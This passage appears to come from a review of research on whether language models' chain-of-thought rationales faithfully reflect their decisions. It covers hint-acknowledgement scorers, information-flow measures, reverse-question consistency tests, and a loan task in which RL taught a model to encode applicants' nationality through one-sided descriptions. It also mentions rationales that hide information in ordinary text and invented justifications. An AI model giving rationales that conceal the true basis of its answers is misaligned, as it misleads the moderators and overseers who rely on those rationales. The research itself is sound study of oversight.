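| 38 text patterns | Words that refer to the hint | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote by three language models | A match, or a majority who find an acknowledgement | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Use of the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The text patterns rate this rationale as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude rates it as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. For flattering hints like this one, the combined scorer rated 97.3% of rationales as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Claude. Only the combined scorer rated the rationale as faithful in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2.

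The choice of scorer also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the combined scorer but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. No human graded the rationales, and Young doesn't claim that any of the scorers is correct. The stricter standard seems more useful for a moderation classifier, because a rationale that mentions a cue but describes it as having played no part in the decision could easily mislead a moderator.

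Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make a rationale incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of rationales failed the hint test. But replacing the rationale with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. By that measure, the rationale affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

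They also generated many rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma and the professor hint, it was close to 90%. The chance would be that high even if each rationale had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a moderator normally sees only one rationale. Generating more rationales made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

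Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three properties. Let X be the input, R the rationale and L the model's label.

- **Sufficiency:** the rationale leaves little uncertainty about the label, so H(L|R) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the rationale is known, the input says almost nothing more about the label, so I(X;L|R) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the rationale changes the label.

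None of these properties guarantees another. The loan model would probably do fairly well on all three, even though its rationales never revealed the rule. The rationales were one-sided enough to indicate the decision, and when the nationality changed, the decision usually followed the rationale. Testing for these properties can detect a label that doesn't depend on the rationale, but it can't show that the rationale gives the true reason.

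The measures can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. One measure of necessity, based on how the answer probabilities shift when the model can't see its rationale, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, agreed with the panel's ranking. But the panel relied on judgements by language models, a kind of scoring that Young found unstable.

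A better check is to train models with known faults and see whether a measure detects them. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for several faults, including rationales that hide information in ordinary-looking text and filler rationales written while the model computes the answer internally.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is a poor measure of whether that reasoning is faithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that a post-hoc rationale can still be faithful, since a model may settle on a label and then describe its reasons accurately. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without a rationale mostly when the model already leaned strongly towards one answer. Unfaithful rationales were more common when the model leaned only weakly.

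Making the label depend entirely on the text wouldn't remove the problem. Arditi and colleagues took their loan task from an earlier study by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model first rewrote each application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and the other unfavourably, so nationality still determined the decision.

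### Asking the question in reverse

Another test needs no hints and no access to the model's internals. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". It excluded ambiguous pairs, so answering "yes" to both or "no" to both would be a contradiction.

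Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these wrong answers included the claim that places on different continents can't meaningfully be compared in this way.

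The main test used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and the correct answer to the version it got wrong more often went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
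| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the study reported contradiction rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. Better filtering of ambiguous questions lowered these rates, so some of the apparent contradictions had come from the questions. The models built to reason did well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when given a much larger thinking budget, partly because it invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

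Some contradictions may come from memory, since a change in wording can lead a model to recall a different date or size. In 52% of the median model's unfaithful pairs, the model gave inconsistent facts but kept the same argument. In another 18%, it changed its argument but not its facts, which differences in recall can't explain.

A marketplace could ask its classifier both "Does this message break the rule?" and "Does this message comply with the rule?". If it gives the same answer to both, at least one rationale must be wrong. Opposite answers are much weaker evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues describe this kind of consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. For example, a program that only searched for the phrase "message me" would always pass, because it would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.
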